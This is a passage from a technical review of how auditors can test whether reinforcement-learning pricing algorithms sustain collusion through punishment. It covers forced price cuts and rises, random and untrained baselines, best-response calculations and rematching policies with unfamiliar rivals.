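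This ratio depends heavily on the size of the forced cut. In the 2020 experiments, the rival's price fell from 1.78 to about 1.54 whether the cut was 0.16 or 0.04, which gives a ratio of 1.5 for the larger cut and about 6 for the smaller one. Two audits can be compared on this ratio only if they use similar cuts.

*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) applies the correction to the whole price path. The authors force one firm to charge four grid steps less than its rival and follow both firms for 25 periods, alongside an undisturbed copy of the simulation. They then calculate how a static best responder would have reacted to the deviating firm's prices and subtract that reaction from the rival's actual one. In starting states where the rival could observe the cut, best responses accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment. The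 test of whether any punishment remained after the subtraction was inconclusive, and it was planned with only about an even chance of detecting an effect.

The design also made punishment harder to detect. The policies sorted past prices into four bands, and in 43 percent of starting states the forced cut stayed within the same band, so the rival could not respond to it. The correction can also subtract too much, because a rival that punishes keeps the deviating firm's price low for longer, which lowers the calculated best responses too.

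### Forcing a price rise

The auditor repeats the test but raises one firm's price for a period instead of lowering it. If a firm at 1.78 charges 1.93 for one period, its own profit falls from 0.323 to 0.260 and its rival's rises to 0.397. Raising the price is already unprofitable, so no punishment is needed to deter it. A rival maximising its current profit against a price of 1.93 would charge 1.66, so taking advantage of the higher price can't explain a fall well below that level.

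Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, report that price rises, like price cuts, lead to aggressive price wars. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same when they raised one firm's price to the monopoly level in each of their 1,024 pairs. In 960 pairs, the rival's price fell from 1.78 to about 1.51 and then recovered. After a price cut, it had fallen to about 1.47, so the two responses were nearly equally severe. Because the rival responds similarly to an undercut and to a move towards the monopoly price, they conclude that its behaviour is more consistent with a system returning to its attractor than with a rule for deterring cuts.

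However, an equilibrium strategy may punish any departure from the agreed prices. Win-stay lose-shift, for example, responds with a period of low prices to both a rise from 1.78 to 1.93 and a cut to 1.62, and it still deters the cut. Both studies accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Epivent and Lambin add that no documented human cartel has behaved this way.

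Epivent and Lambin also found that algorithms can settle at outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punish departures from those too, which is harder to reconcile with collusion. This happened when the price grid extended further below the Nash price, and the algorithms punished price increases towards it. Neither firm gains from such an arrangement, although repeated-game theory permits it, since a firm may accept a poor profit if departing would bring a worse one. The algorithms seem to punish departures from whatever prices they have settled on, which makes it less likely that they developed price wars because high prices are profitable.

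A forced rise is most informative when the rival does not respond to it. If prices fall after a cut but not after a rise, the policy treats the two differently, as a deterrent would. If prices fall after both, the policy may punish every departure, or it may set low prices in most off-path states. Either way, a firm that undercuts faces the same loss.

### Testing policies that have learned nothing

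The auditor can run the forced cut on policies with random Q-tables to find out how much of the pattern comes from how the simulation works. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random values from the same range as the values in trained tables, and tested each pair from five starting states.

| Result | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that returned to the old prices | 5,079 of 5,120 (99.2%) | 3,605 of 5,120 (70.4%) |
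| Average steps to return, when they did | 5.14 | 14.08 |
| Returns that ended at a price index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Training makes the return faster and more reliable, but untrained tables also return in most trials, so the return alone is weak evidence of punishment.

The comparison covers only the return, not how far prices fall or what the cut costs. We can estimate both for a simple case. Suppose a random pair has settled at 1.78 and, in any other state, each policy is equally likely to charge any of the 15 prices. The rival's first reply to a cut would then average 1.70, and it would be below 1.78 in 60 percent of such pairs. The rival's price fell in 98.9 percent of the trained pairs, to an average close to the Nash price. A fall this deep and consistent must come from training.

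Whether the cut loses money distinguishes trained from random policies less clearly. den Boer and colleagues calculate that two firms pricing at random in this market earn about 0.280 each, 0.043 less than at a price of 1.78. A single period of random pricing therefore costs the deviating firm 0.041 after discounting, more than the 0.032 it gains from a cut to 1.62. Random pairs usually take many periods to return to their starting prices, so the cut would lose money on average even though neither policy had learned anything. An auditor who wants to attribute the loss to training should start random pairs from the same high prices and record how often the cut loses money, as a baseline for the 92 percent found among trained pairs.

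Besides random tables, a policy that training has barely changed is a useful baseline. With the initial Q-values of the 2020 experiments, every policy would charge 1.58 in every state. Suppose training had changed only one entry in each policy, so that each firm charges 1.78 if both did so last period and 1.58 otherwise. Any departure from 1.78, up or down, would then send both prices to 1.58. Each firm would earn 0.265 per period at that price, so neither would gain from a cut.

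The average reply in the 2020 experiments was 1.54, only one grid step below the 1.58 these hypothetical policies would charge. But the hypothetical policies would stay at 1.58 for ever, while trained pairs raise their prices again. Initial values could therefore explain much of the fall but not the recovery. Random tables often produce a recovery but produce the fall less consistently, so an auditor needs both baselines.

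### Whether overshooting shows punishment

Overshooting after a small price cut does not by itself show punishment, because both baselines also overshoot and neither contains a learned punishment. Calvano and colleagues treat overshooting as evidence of punishment because prices drifting back to their resting level would not first move further from it. But in the random-table example, the rival's average reply of 1.70 is already below a forced price of 1.74, and with the initial-value policies, both firms fall to 1.58.

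Prices also fall well below where they started after a forced rise, even though the rise would be unprofitable without that fall. This further weakens the argument that the response is a punishment. Overshooting shows that the policies set low prices in the states around the attractor, but not why training produced those prices.

### Running known punishers through the test

A test that finds no punishment is convincing only if it can detect punishment when it exists. The auditor can check this by writing policies that punish by design and running the same test on them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran their forgiving and grim policies only against a scripted rival, so their results do not show how two such policies would respond to each other after a one-period cut.

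In the next table, both firms follow the same rule, with a high price of 1.78 and a punishment price of 1.47. Under the forgiving and grim rules, firms punish any price below a threshold between 1.62 and 1.78, and under the grim rule they never stop punishing. The profits can be worked out by hand from the demand formula, with δ at 0.95.

| Rule | Prices after a cut to 1.62 | Net gain from the cut | Prices after a rise to 1.93 |
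|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.78 | Both return to 1.78 at once | +0.03 | Both return to 1.78 at once |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Both charge 1.47 once, then return | −0.06 | Both charge 1.47 once, then return |
| Forgiving | The firms alternate between 1.78 and 1.47 | −1.46 | Both return to 1.78 at once |
| Grim | Both end at 1.47 for good | −1.95 | Both return to 1.78 at once |

The net gain correctly separates the three punishment rules from the constant price, but whether prices return to their earlier level does not. Prices return immediately when both firms always charge 1.78, and never return when both follow the forgiving rule. Under that rule, the rival punishes the cut by charging 1.47, which triggers a punishment from the first firm a period later, and the firms keep punishing each other in turn. An auditor who required prices to recover would wrongly conclude that the forgiving and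 grim rules are not punishment rules.

Tran and Yu tried a one-period test on known punishers. They instructed language-model agents to hold the monopoly price and answer a price cut with one period at the Nash price. The agents lowered their prices by 1.72 times the size of the cut, and the cut lost money, so the test detected them.

The test was less successful in a simulated financial market, where two traders know the value of an asset and can raise their joint profit by both trading less. A trader punishes a rival that trades more by trading more aggressively itself. When traders instructed to punish could observe each other's orders, their average response was 0.34 on Tran and Yu's scale of trading intensity. When they could observe only the total of all orders, including random ones, the response was 0.06 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The traders often reacted to random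 fluctuations instead of the forced deviation. A negative result in such a market would be weak evidence about the audited policies, so the known punishers should observe exactly what the audited policy observes, including any noise.

### A price war that protects only one firm

den Boer and colleagues constructed an example in which the usual pattern appears although the two policies do not form an equilibrium. Each firm has only two prices, the monopoly price C (1.925) and the Nash price D (1.473). The profits per period are:

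| Own price | Rival's price | Own profit |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | R = 0.3375 |
| C | D | S = 0.1180 |
| D | C | T = 0.3679 |
| D | D | P = 0.2229 |

A policy consists of four entries, one for each combination of last period's prices.

| Last period's prices (own, rival's) | Firm 1 charges | Firm 2 charges |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | C | C |
| C, D | C | D |
| D, C | D | C |
| D, D | C | C |

Firm 1 charges D only after it has undercut firm 2. Firm 2 charges D only after firm 1 has undercut it. If both start at C and the auditor forces firm 1 to charge D, the prices develop as follows:

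1. In period 1, firm 1 charges D and earns T, while firm 2 still charges C.
2. In period 2, firm 1's last prices were (D, C) and firm 2's were (C, D), so both charge D and earn P.
3. In period 3, both firms' last prices were (D, D), so both return to C and earn R.

Over these periods, firm 1 earns T + δP + δ²R instead of R + δR + δ²R. The cut loses money if

δ > (T − R) / (R − P) = 0.0304 / 0.1146 = 0.265,

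which holds easily at a δ of 0.95. The rival's price fell, the cut did not pay and prices recovered, just as in the 2020 experiments.

If the auditor forces firm 2 to charge D instead, firm 1's last prices are (C, D) and firm 2's are (D, C), so both charge C in the next period. Firm 2 gains 0.030 and goes unpunished. It could charge D for ever and earn 0.368 per period, because firm 1 would keep charging C. Firm 2's policy is therefore not a best response to firm 1's, and the price stays high only because firm 2 does not undercut firm 1.

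The example shows that the pattern does not prove that two policies are in equilibrium. It is less convincing as an example of a price war without punishment, because firm 2 deters firm 1. If firm 1 charged D in every period, firm 2 would alternate between D and C, and firm 1 would earn 0.295 on average, less than the 0.3375 it earns by keeping to C. Firm 1 does not punish firm 2, however, and an auditor who tests both firms will discover this.

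One-sided pairs are also unlikely to explain most of the evidence from the standard market. The two algorithms in each pair are identical before training, so either is equally likely to become the unprotected one. If a fifth of the pairs were like the example, a price cut forced on one firm would be profitable in about a tenth of all pairs for this reason alone. In the two large experiments, it was profitable in only about 5 to 8 percent.

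When den Boer and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs in their two-price market, high prices were common even without a collusive equilibrium. About 41 percent of pairs ended with both firms playing win-stay lose-shift and 2.4 percent with both playing a grim trigger, yet both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time. They recommend defining the punishment pattern in advance, counting the runs that show it, and testing permanent price cuts and rises as well as one-period ones. A permanent cut by firm 2 would immediately expose the weakness in their example.

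### Retraining where punishment cannot work

The remaining control retrains the algorithms without memory or without concern for future profit. If prices are still high, something other than punishment must be keeping them there. This control requires the firm's training program or a close copy, so an auditor who has only the frozen policy cannot run it.

When Calvano and colleagues removed the algorithms' memory, the profit gain was only slightly larger than the price grid alone could produce. The gain was also low at a δ of 0.35. They argue from these results that if algorithms price almost competitively when competition is the only equilibrium, but well above that level when other equilibria exist, the algorithms must have learned more sophisticated strategies in the second case.

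This is good evidence about the training method, but both changes also affect how well the algorithms learn. Without memory, the Q-table shrinks from 3,375 cells to 15, so the average cell receives 225 times as many updates. The memoryless algorithms may price competitively partly because they find profitable cuts that the others miss.

When δ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly again, although future profits counted for even less. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the weight of new information in the Q-table, which is roughly α(1 − δ). With α at 0.15, the weight rises 20-fold, from 0.0075 at δ = 0.95 to 0.15 at δ = 0. Fast updating makes an algorithm forget what it has learned while its rival is still exploring.

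Other experiments have produced high prices where retaliation was impossible. Arslan and colleagues compared algorithms that kept the same partner throughout training with algorithms that changed partners. Even when the algorithms could not observe their rival's price, keeping the same partner raised their final profits by 0.52 of the gap between the Nash and monopoly levels. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it is less reliable than their planned tests. Two algorithms that always learn together may receive high profits at the same time, which would raise both sets of estimates without either algorithm responding to the other. About half of the predictions the researchers made in advance from this theory proved correct.

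Near-competitive prices in the control are therefore evidence of punishment only for the algorithm and market that the researchers retrained. High prices in the control are easier to interpret. In Tran and Yu's financial market, Q-learning traders that valued the future covered 0.86 of the distance from competitive trading to the cartel outcome, which could easily be mistaken for collusion. But traders that ignored the future went further, to 1.24, and neither kind of trader responded to a forced deviation by its rival. Random orders sometimes made aggressive trading look unprofitable, and the algorithms then stopped trying it. When Tran and Yu also updated the values of orders that the algorithms had not placed, the figure fell to −0.10, close to the competitive level.

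## Checking whether any deviation pays

A forced price cut tests only one plan, undercutting for a single period and then returning to the old policy. A firm could also undercut for ten periods, cut its price every second period, or keep its price low while the rival punishes it. If any of these plans earns more than the firm's current policy, the rival's response does not deter deviation, even if a single cut loses money. An auditor who has a frozen copy of the rival's policy can calculate the most profitable plan exactly.

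### How a longer deviation can pay when one cut does not

Suppose two firms can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 3 per period if both price high and 1 if both price low. If only one prices low, it earns 5.2 and the other earns 0. The discount factor δ is 0.95. One firm always prices high. Its rival punishes an undercut by pricing low for one period and then prices high again, whatever the firm did during the punishment.

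| The firm's plan | Profit in period 1 | Profit in period 2 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in both periods | 3 | 3 | 5.85 |
| Low once, then high | 5.2 | 0 | 5.20 |
| Low in both periods | 5.2 | 1 | 6.15 |

The rival prices high in period 3 under all three plans, so two periods are enough to compare them. A single cut earns 5.20, less than the 5.85 from pricing high in both periods, so it would look unprofitable in a forced-cut test. But pricing low in both periods earns 6.15. A firm that priced low forever would earn 5.2 and 1 in alternating periods, for a discounted total of 6.15 / (1 − 0.95²) = 63.08. Always pricing high is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60, so the firm would gain 3.08, or 5.1 percent.

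The one-period test misses this profitable deviation because, after forcing the cut, it returns control to the firm's policy, which prices high during the punishment and earns 0 instead of the 1 it would earn by pricing low. If the firm's policy were win-stay lose-shift, it would price low in that period, and the same cut against the same rival would gain 0.30. The test's result therefore depends on the deviating firm's policy as well as the rival's punishment.

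In this market, one period of low prices cannot deter a cut. The firm gains 2.2 from the cut, and one period of punishment costs it only 1.9 (a loss of 2, discounted by 0.95). One firm in den Boer and colleagues' counterexample follows the same rule as the rival here, but with their payoffs the rule does deter constant low pricing.

### Computing the best response

Freezing the rival's policy turns the market into a decision problem for one firm, because the rival's prices now follow a known rule. Write r(s) for the price that the rival's policy charges in state s. The highest discounted profit the firm can earn from that state is

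V(s) = max over p of [π(p, r(s)) + δ × V(p, r(s))].

Here π(p, r(s)) is the firm's profit in the current period. The next state is (p, r(s)), since those are the prices the two firms have just charged.

In the two-price market, only the rival's next price matters. Write A for the situation in which the rival is about to price high and B for the one in which it is about to price low. The first option in each line is to price high and the second is to price low:

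V(A) = max of [3 + 0.95 × V(A)] and [5.2 + 0.95 × V(B)]

V(B) = max of [0 + 0.95 × V(A)] and [1 + 0.95 × V(A)]

Pricing low is better in B, so V(B) = 1 + 0.95 × V(A). If the firm also prices low in A, substituting V(B) gives V(A) = 63.08. Pricing high once in A and then following this plan is worth 3 + 0.95 × 63.08 = 62.92, which is less. The firm's best response is therefore to price low in every period.

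The standard market has 225 states and 15 prices, so one pass through the formula compares 3,375 options. The auditor can start with V at zero in every state and repeat the calculation, which reduces the largest error by at least 5 percent each time. No firm can earn more than 0.427 in a period, so V is at most 8.54, and about 220 passes bring it to within 0.0001 of the exact answer. The auditor can shorten the calculation further because states in which the rival is about to charge the same price offer the firm identical options, so at most 15 of the 225 values are distinct.

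The auditor then runs the two frozen policies from their long-run state and adds up the firm's discounted profits. The best-response gain is V in that state minus this total. The auditor must calculate it for both firms and, if prices cycle, at every point of the cycle.

This calculation covers every possible plan. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) point out in *Learning to Charge More* that a firm whose rivals have one period of memory cannot do better by using a longer history itself. An error in the demand model can change which plan is best, so the auditor should solve the problem again for each plausible set of demand parameters.

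If prices are high and a cut would raise the firm's profit for the current period, a gain of zero means that the rival's response makes every deviation unprofitable, which would establish deterrence between these two policies. A gain of zero is not evidence of punishment by itself, because two firms that always charge the Nash price also have a gain of zero. Very small positive gains should not count against deterrence, since a price grid rarely contains the exact best price. Calvano and colleagues attribute many of their near misses to an algorithm settling on the grid price just above the ideal one when the price just below would have been better, or the reverse.

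### Two studies with very different results

Calvano and colleagues report that both policies were best responses along the long-run path in 50.5 percent of the 1,000 runs in their main experiment. The share was 67 percent among runs with constant prices, 29 percent for cycles of two price pairs and 2.5 percent for longer cycles. Cycles do worse partly because they contain more states in which a policy can fail the test. The average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2 percent on the path, and it never exceeded 1.2 percent in the other learning settings they tried.

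Prices were also no lower in the runs that passed the test. The average profit gain was 0.854 in those runs and 0.849 over all runs. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the high prices do not come from a failure to optimise, and that a trained algorithm leaves little room for exploitation "no matter how smart the opponent is".

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved the full decision problem for each of their 2,048 frozen policies. The best response earned 17.5 percent more than the firm's own policy on average, with a median of 16.2 percent and a maximum of 93.7 percent. Only 124 policies were exact best responses, and both policies were best responses in only one of the 1,024 pairs. Yet a single cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of the pairs. They conclude that prices stay high because neither algorithm tries the profitable deviations.

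Undercutting alone usually can't raise a firm's profit by 17.5 percent. If both firms have settled at 1.78, a firm that cut its price to 1.62 forever, against a rival that never responded, would earn 0.355 per period instead of 0.323, only 10 percent more. If the firms have settled at unequal prices, one has more to gain from undercutting and the other has less. The most profitable plans therefore probably involve leading the rival into states where its table lists a price above 1.78, and undercutting it there. Many of these off-path entries may be left over from early training.

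To find out whether this is happening, the auditor should follow the best plan period by period and record the rival's prices. If the rival alternates between its usual price and a punishment price, the punishment is too weak. If the rival keeps charging more than it did before the deviation, the gain comes from exploiting odd entries in the rival's table. A competitor without that table would need long and costly experiments to find the plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that no learning algorithm solves this problem exactly, and use the calculation to measure how far the policies are from a best response.

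The training schedule does not explain the whole difference between the two studies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs to the 2020 stopping rule. A single price cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best response still gained 10.4 percent on average. Five pairs are too few to show how common such large gains are under that rule.

### What the 2020 loss measure compares

The two studies may have measured different things. Calvano and colleagues calculate what they call the "true" Q-table for each algorithm, assuming that the rival keeps to its final policy. They then compare the price the algorithm charges in a state with the price that has the highest value in this table. The "Q-loss" is the profit the algorithm forfeits, as a percentage.

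The paper's description is ambiguous about which later prices the table assumes, so it is unclear whether this allows a firm to keep deviating. Calvano and colleagues call the highest-valued prices best responses to the rival's policy, which implies that the firm also chooses its later prices optimally. But they write that the values come from a system of linear equations, and the equations are linear if the firm returns to its own policy after the current period. With optimal later prices, each equation contains a maximum and is not linear, although a program can find the solution by solving a series of linear systems.

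The two-price example shows how much this matters. All three measures below compare the same two policies while both firms are pricing high:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response gain | 63.08 − 60 | 3.08 (5.1%) |
| Loss from charging the policy's price once, with optimal prices afterwards | 63.08 − 62.92 | 0.15 (0.2%) |
| Gain from the best one-period change, with the firm's own policy afterwards | No change pays | 0 |

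If the 2020 table assumed optimal later prices, the Q-loss is the measure in the second row. When prices are constant, the Q-loss is one twentieth of the best-response gain, because the firm repeats the same mistake every period and the discounted periods add up to 20. An average Q-loss of 0.2 percent would then correspond to a best-response gain of about 4 percent. It would also mean that no deviation is profitable in the 50.5 percent of runs that passed, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of one pair in 1,024.

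If the table assumed a return to the firm's own policy, the Q-loss is the measure in the third row, and the studies don't conflict. A small loss on the path would mean that changing the price for one period gains little, whereas the 2026 study measured the gains from longer plans. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the 2020 procedure this way. The reference to linear equations supports this reading, as does the near absence of exact best responses in their sample. On this reading, the 2020 figures don't rule out large gains for a clever opponent.

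The 2020 results also don't rule out large gains off the path, where the average Q-loss over all 225 states was 1.8 percent. In the two-price example, the cut costs the firm 0.65, but pricing low during the punishment then earns it 1 more than its own policy would, or 0.95 after discounting. The plan therefore gains 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30 every two periods, for a discounted total of 3.08. If a plan in the standard market could gain 1.8 percent in every period, the total would be about 36 percent. An overall gain of 17.5 percent requires only about half that gain per period.

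Training could easily produce policies that make a single price cut unprofitable but leave a longer series of price changes profitable, because late in training the algorithms seldom try two random prices in a row, as in Courthoud's experiment.

Running both calculations on the same policies would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure. The programs needed to train the policies are public. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) deposited their code and scripts as *Data and Code for "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion"*. In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) translated the original program into Python and confirmed the high profits and the price wars.

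### Nash equilibrium on the path and subgame perfection

Two policies are in Nash equilibrium on the path if neither firm can gain by switching to any other plan, starting from their long-run state. They form a subgame perfect equilibrium if this holds from every state, including states that follow a price cut. Subgame perfection is the formal version of Harrington's requirement that punishment be credible.

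Tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last price, meets only the weaker condition in the two-price market. When both firms follow it and price high, each earns 60 in total. The best way to undercut is to price low once, earning 5.2, and then return to the high price, earning 0 for one period while the rival copies the cut. This is worth 5.2 + 0.95² × 60 = 59.35 in total, so no deviation pays.

Suppose the rival has undercut anyway. Under tit-for-tat, the firm now prices low while the rival copies the firm's earlier high price. The two firms then take turns undercutting each other, and the firm earns 5.2, 0, 5.2, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 53.33. If it ignored the cut and priced high, both firms would return to the high price immediately and it would earn 60. So although the threat of punishment deters the rival from undercutting, the firm would earn more by not carrying it out.

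This weakness has no immediate effect in a frozen policy, because the program charges the punishment price even when that is unprofitable. The auditor can therefore use Nash equilibrium on the path to test whether the policy deters price cuts at the time of the snapshot. Subgame perfection matters more for how long the deterrent will last, since a firm that retrained or revised its policy might remove a punishment that loses it money.

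Calvano and colleagues very rarely found subgame perfect equilibria, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning the best price for so many states by trial and error. Subgame perfection is a demanding condition because both policies must be best responses in every state. In the equations above, a firm's best price depends only on the price its rival is about to charge, so each firm's price must determine the other's, unless two prices tie for best. Without ties, the two firms could charge at most 15 different pairs of prices across all 225 states. Policies whose off-path prices are almost random will fail this condition.

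Den Boer and colleagues allowed only two prices, so they could check all 256 pairs of strategies. In their market without random exploration, a pair can be an equilibrium only if both firms always charge the Nash price, both play a grim trigger, or both play win-stay lose-shift. About 53 percent of their 1,000 training runs ended in none of these. Their definition requires a best response in every state, so this share may include pairs, such as two tit-for-tat policies, that are in equilibrium on the path. The share therefore isn't directly comparable with the roughly 50 percent of runs that failed the 2020 on-path test.

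### When training can produce a punishing equilibrium

A strategy that punishes price cuts cannot be an equilibrium while the rival still sets most of its prices at random. den Boer and colleagues calculate that, in their two-price market with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, a grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only once the chance of a random price falls below 51.5 percent, and win-stay lose-shift only once it falls below 29.2 percent. Under their training schedule, the chance fell to these thresholds after 6,633 and 12,308 periods, respectively, and the algorithms began to settle on each strategy only after its threshold had been reached.

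Chica and colleagues ask what a Q-table must contain for a high price to persist. In their model, any number of firms explore until a fixed deadline and afterwards always charge the price with the highest Q-value. If all of them charged the high price in the last period of exploration, they will charge it forever under two conditions:

1. In the state where every firm has just charged the high price, that price has the highest Q-value in each firm's table.
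2. In that state, no other price has a Q-value above the discounted profit from charging the high price forever.

The second condition is necessary because the Q-value of the high price moves towards that profit as the firms repeat the price. At a price of 1.78 in the standard market, the Q-value approaches 6.46. If the table valued a cut at 6.50, the algorithm would eventually try it. Both conditions concern only the estimates in the table, so they can hold even if the cut would in fact be profitable.

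The Q-values in the other states determine whether the policies punish a price cut. If the high price has the highest Q-value in every state, the firms never respond to a cut, and their policies are not an equilibrium unless the high price is a one-shot Nash equilibrium. If the competitive price has the highest Q-value in every other state, the policies are grim triggers, which are subgame perfect if δ is high enough for the loss from permanent competitive pricing to outweigh the gain from an undercut. With the payoffs of 3, 5.2 and 1 used above, δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 2.2 / 2 = 1.1, which holds for any δ above about 0.52.

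A third kind of table returns to the competitive price after a deviation and then raises prices in steps. This resembles the gradual recovery in the 2020 experiments, but Chica and colleagues do not show that such policies are an equilibrium. With a single step, the rule is win-stay lose-shift, which fails to deter a cut in the two-price market above.

Chica and colleagues also prove that training can lead to a permanently high price, but their proof doesn't involve punishment. They start every Q-value at zero and consider the case where all firms charge the high price throughout exploration. The Q-value of undercutting then stays at zero because no firm has tried it. With two firms and 15 prices, their lower bound on the probability of this outcome is at most 1 in 50,625. The bound covers only this case, so it doesn't estimate how often high prices persist. By the same argument, the competitive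 price can also persist if the firms try no other price during exploration.

The grim-trigger and stepwise results, by contrast, assume that the table already contains the punishing entries. They show which tables would punish a deviation, but not that Q-learning will produce such tables. Chica and colleagues note, however, that after long exploration, when an algorithm has updated its values for deviations many times, a low value for undercutting can reflect learned punishment rather than lack of experience.

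## Testing a policy against rivals it did not train with

The forced cut, the control tests and the best-response calculation all pair a policy with the rival it trained against, so they do not show whether the policy would punish any firm that undercut it or whether the price war occurs only between policies that trained together. An auditor can test this by replacing the rival with a policy from a separate training run or with a simple scripted rule.

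### Pairing policies from separate runs

Rematching takes four steps:

1. Train many pairs separately, with the same settings but different random seeds, and freeze all the policies.
2. Combine firm 1's policy from one run with firm 2's policy from another. Keeping each policy in its original role preserves the order of the two prices in the state.
3. Run the new pair from each of the 225 states until play repeats, and average the long-run prices.
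4. Repeat this for many combinations, and compare the result with the original pairs.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, paired policies from different training runs that varied only in the random seed. They used the standard demand formula with a grid of 20 prices, switched learning off and started each new pair from a random state. The original pairs had responded to a forced price cut with the usual price war and recovery, but the new pairs earned only about the Nash profit on average. Letting them play longer made no difference, because policies that no longer learn soon repeat the same sequence of prices.

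In 2020, Calvano and colleagues paired their trained policies with new rivals. They left learning on and switched off only random exploration, so an algorithm could still change its policy if its usual price earned less than expected against the new rival. The profit gain dropped to about 20 percent at first and then rose again. Learning ended in less than a tenth of the original training time, with the profit gain somewhat below its original level. Switching exploration back on restored the original level.

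Two studies from 2026 repeated the frozen version on 15-price grids. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso formed 2,000 new pairs and averaged results over all 225 starting states, while Eschenbaum and Meylahn formed 500 and started each pair from one random state.

| Study | Learning after rematching | Measure | Original pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | On | Profit gain | 0.85 | About 0.20, then rising |
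| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Off | Profit gain | 0.70 to 0.87, depending on costs | About 0 |
| Eschenbaum and Meylahn | Off | Profit gain | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Off | Price index | 0.669 | 0.134 |

A price index of 0.134 corresponds to a price of about 1.53. If both firms charged that price, the profit gain would be 0.22, so the last row is broadly in line with the others.

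How much the recovery matters depends on how often firms change their prices. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) takes 15 minutes as the time between price updates on Amazon. At that rate, the 40,000 periods in the 2020 chart of rematched pairs would last about 14 months. In the 2026 paper's simulations, some rematched policies with a high learning rate of 0.5 reached a profit gain of about 0.70 within 10,000 periods, or a little over three months. Collusion largely disappeared when one firm had lower costs and each firm could choose the type of policy that served it best, because the low-cost firm then did better with a competitive policy.

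*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a trained Q-learning policy with a pricing agent built on a language model. The pair never reached sustained collusion, either in ten runs with the Q-learning policy frozen or in ten where it kept learning. But each run lasted only 1,000 periods, so the experiment can't rule out a slow recovery like the one reported in 2020.

### What the fall in prices shows

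Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion in this market is "a convention a pair keeps" and not a strategy that either policy has. Their results show that the high price depends on the pair, but they don't rule out that each policy has a punishment rule, because two policies can each punish effectively and still fail to coordinate.

Suppose both policies follow win-stay lose-shift with a high price of 1.78, but firm 1 punishes at 1.47 and firm 2 at 1.51. Each policy returns to 1.78 from every state when paired with a copy of itself, and makes every deviation unprofitable. When the auditor pairs the two policies with each other, each firm keeps punishing until both have charged its own punishment price. This never happens, so 224 of the 225 starting states lead to permanently low prices, and the average price index is 0.03. If the pair starts at 1.78, it stays there, but a single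 price cut leads to permanent punishment.

The starting state matters for trained policies too. If two pairs had each settled with both firms at 1.78, a new pair made of one policy from each will also stay at 1.78 when it starts there, because each policy is in the same state as at the end of its training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that even when the original pairs had converged to the same price, the new pairs had an average index of only 0.138. These new pairs lack a way back to the high price from other states.

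An average over all starting states measures this loss well. But if a firm replaces its policy while both prices are at 1.78, the auditor should start the simulation at 1.78 and then force a cut. Forcing a cut after prices have fallen close to the Nash level reveals little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tried this and could not distinguish the response from ordinary variation in prices.

The new pairs also charge less than either untrained baseline. Random Q-tables average 1.70 (a price index of 0.50), and the initial values of the 2020 experiments give 1.58 (an index of 0.24). Training has therefore led the policies to set low prices in many of the states they reach against an unfamiliar rival. Either a punishment rule or ordinary competitive pricing would have this effect.

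Part of the fall in profits may occur whenever a policy faces an unfamiliar rival. Arslan and colleagues took policies that had always trained with one partner and paired them with a different rival from the same run. Profits fell by 0.18 of the gap between the Nash and monopoly levels. They then tested simpler Q-learning policies against rivals from other runs. Policies that had kept one partner throughout training lost 0.28 of that gap, while policies that had changed partners regularly lost 0.18. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference included zero. Without a comparison group of policies that changed partners, an auditor cannot attribute the whole fall to a convention between two particular policies.

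### Policies that do not observe their rival

Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained algorithms that could observe only their own last price. In markets with higher costs, these algorithms still reached high profits, and rematching them barely changed their profits. The researchers call this robust collusion. They suggest that firms could achieve it by coordinating how they design their algorithms, even if each firm trains its own separately.

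If a policy cannot respond to its rival, as in Courthoud's experiment, surviving rematching is not evidence of punishment, because a new rival can neither bring the policy's price down nor provoke retaliation by undercutting it. Arslan and colleagues' results fit this explanation: when the rival changed, their policies lost 0.33 if they could observe its prices, but only 0.02 if they could not.

When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the algorithms keep learning after rematching, the algorithms' profits fell below those of the frozen policies, possibly because some learned that undercutting was profitable. To show that a punishment rule is part of the policy itself, the auditor would have to find that the policy keeps its price high with unfamiliar rivals and lowers it when they undercut.

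### Scripted rivals

A scripted rival follows a pricing rule that the auditor wrote, so the auditor knows exactly what the policy is responding to. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran each of their 2,048 policies against nine such rules. The average price index was 0.155, ranging from 0.12 against a rival that always charged the Nash price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. The static best response to the monopoly price is 1.66, or 0.41 on the index, so against that rival the policies charged too little on average even to maximise their profit for the current period.

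One test used a grim-trigger opponent, and such a test has to start from the high price. If it started from a random state, the opponent would almost always treat the previous period's prices as a departure from the high price and charge the Nash price from the first period. It would then behave exactly like a rival that always charges the Nash price, so comparing the two would be meaningless.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso set both firms' last prices to the high price and ran each test for 50 periods. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 policies (77 percent) undercut the opponent and set off the permanent punishment. These policies never returned to the high price. The researchers conclude that the policies have no working model of their opponent.

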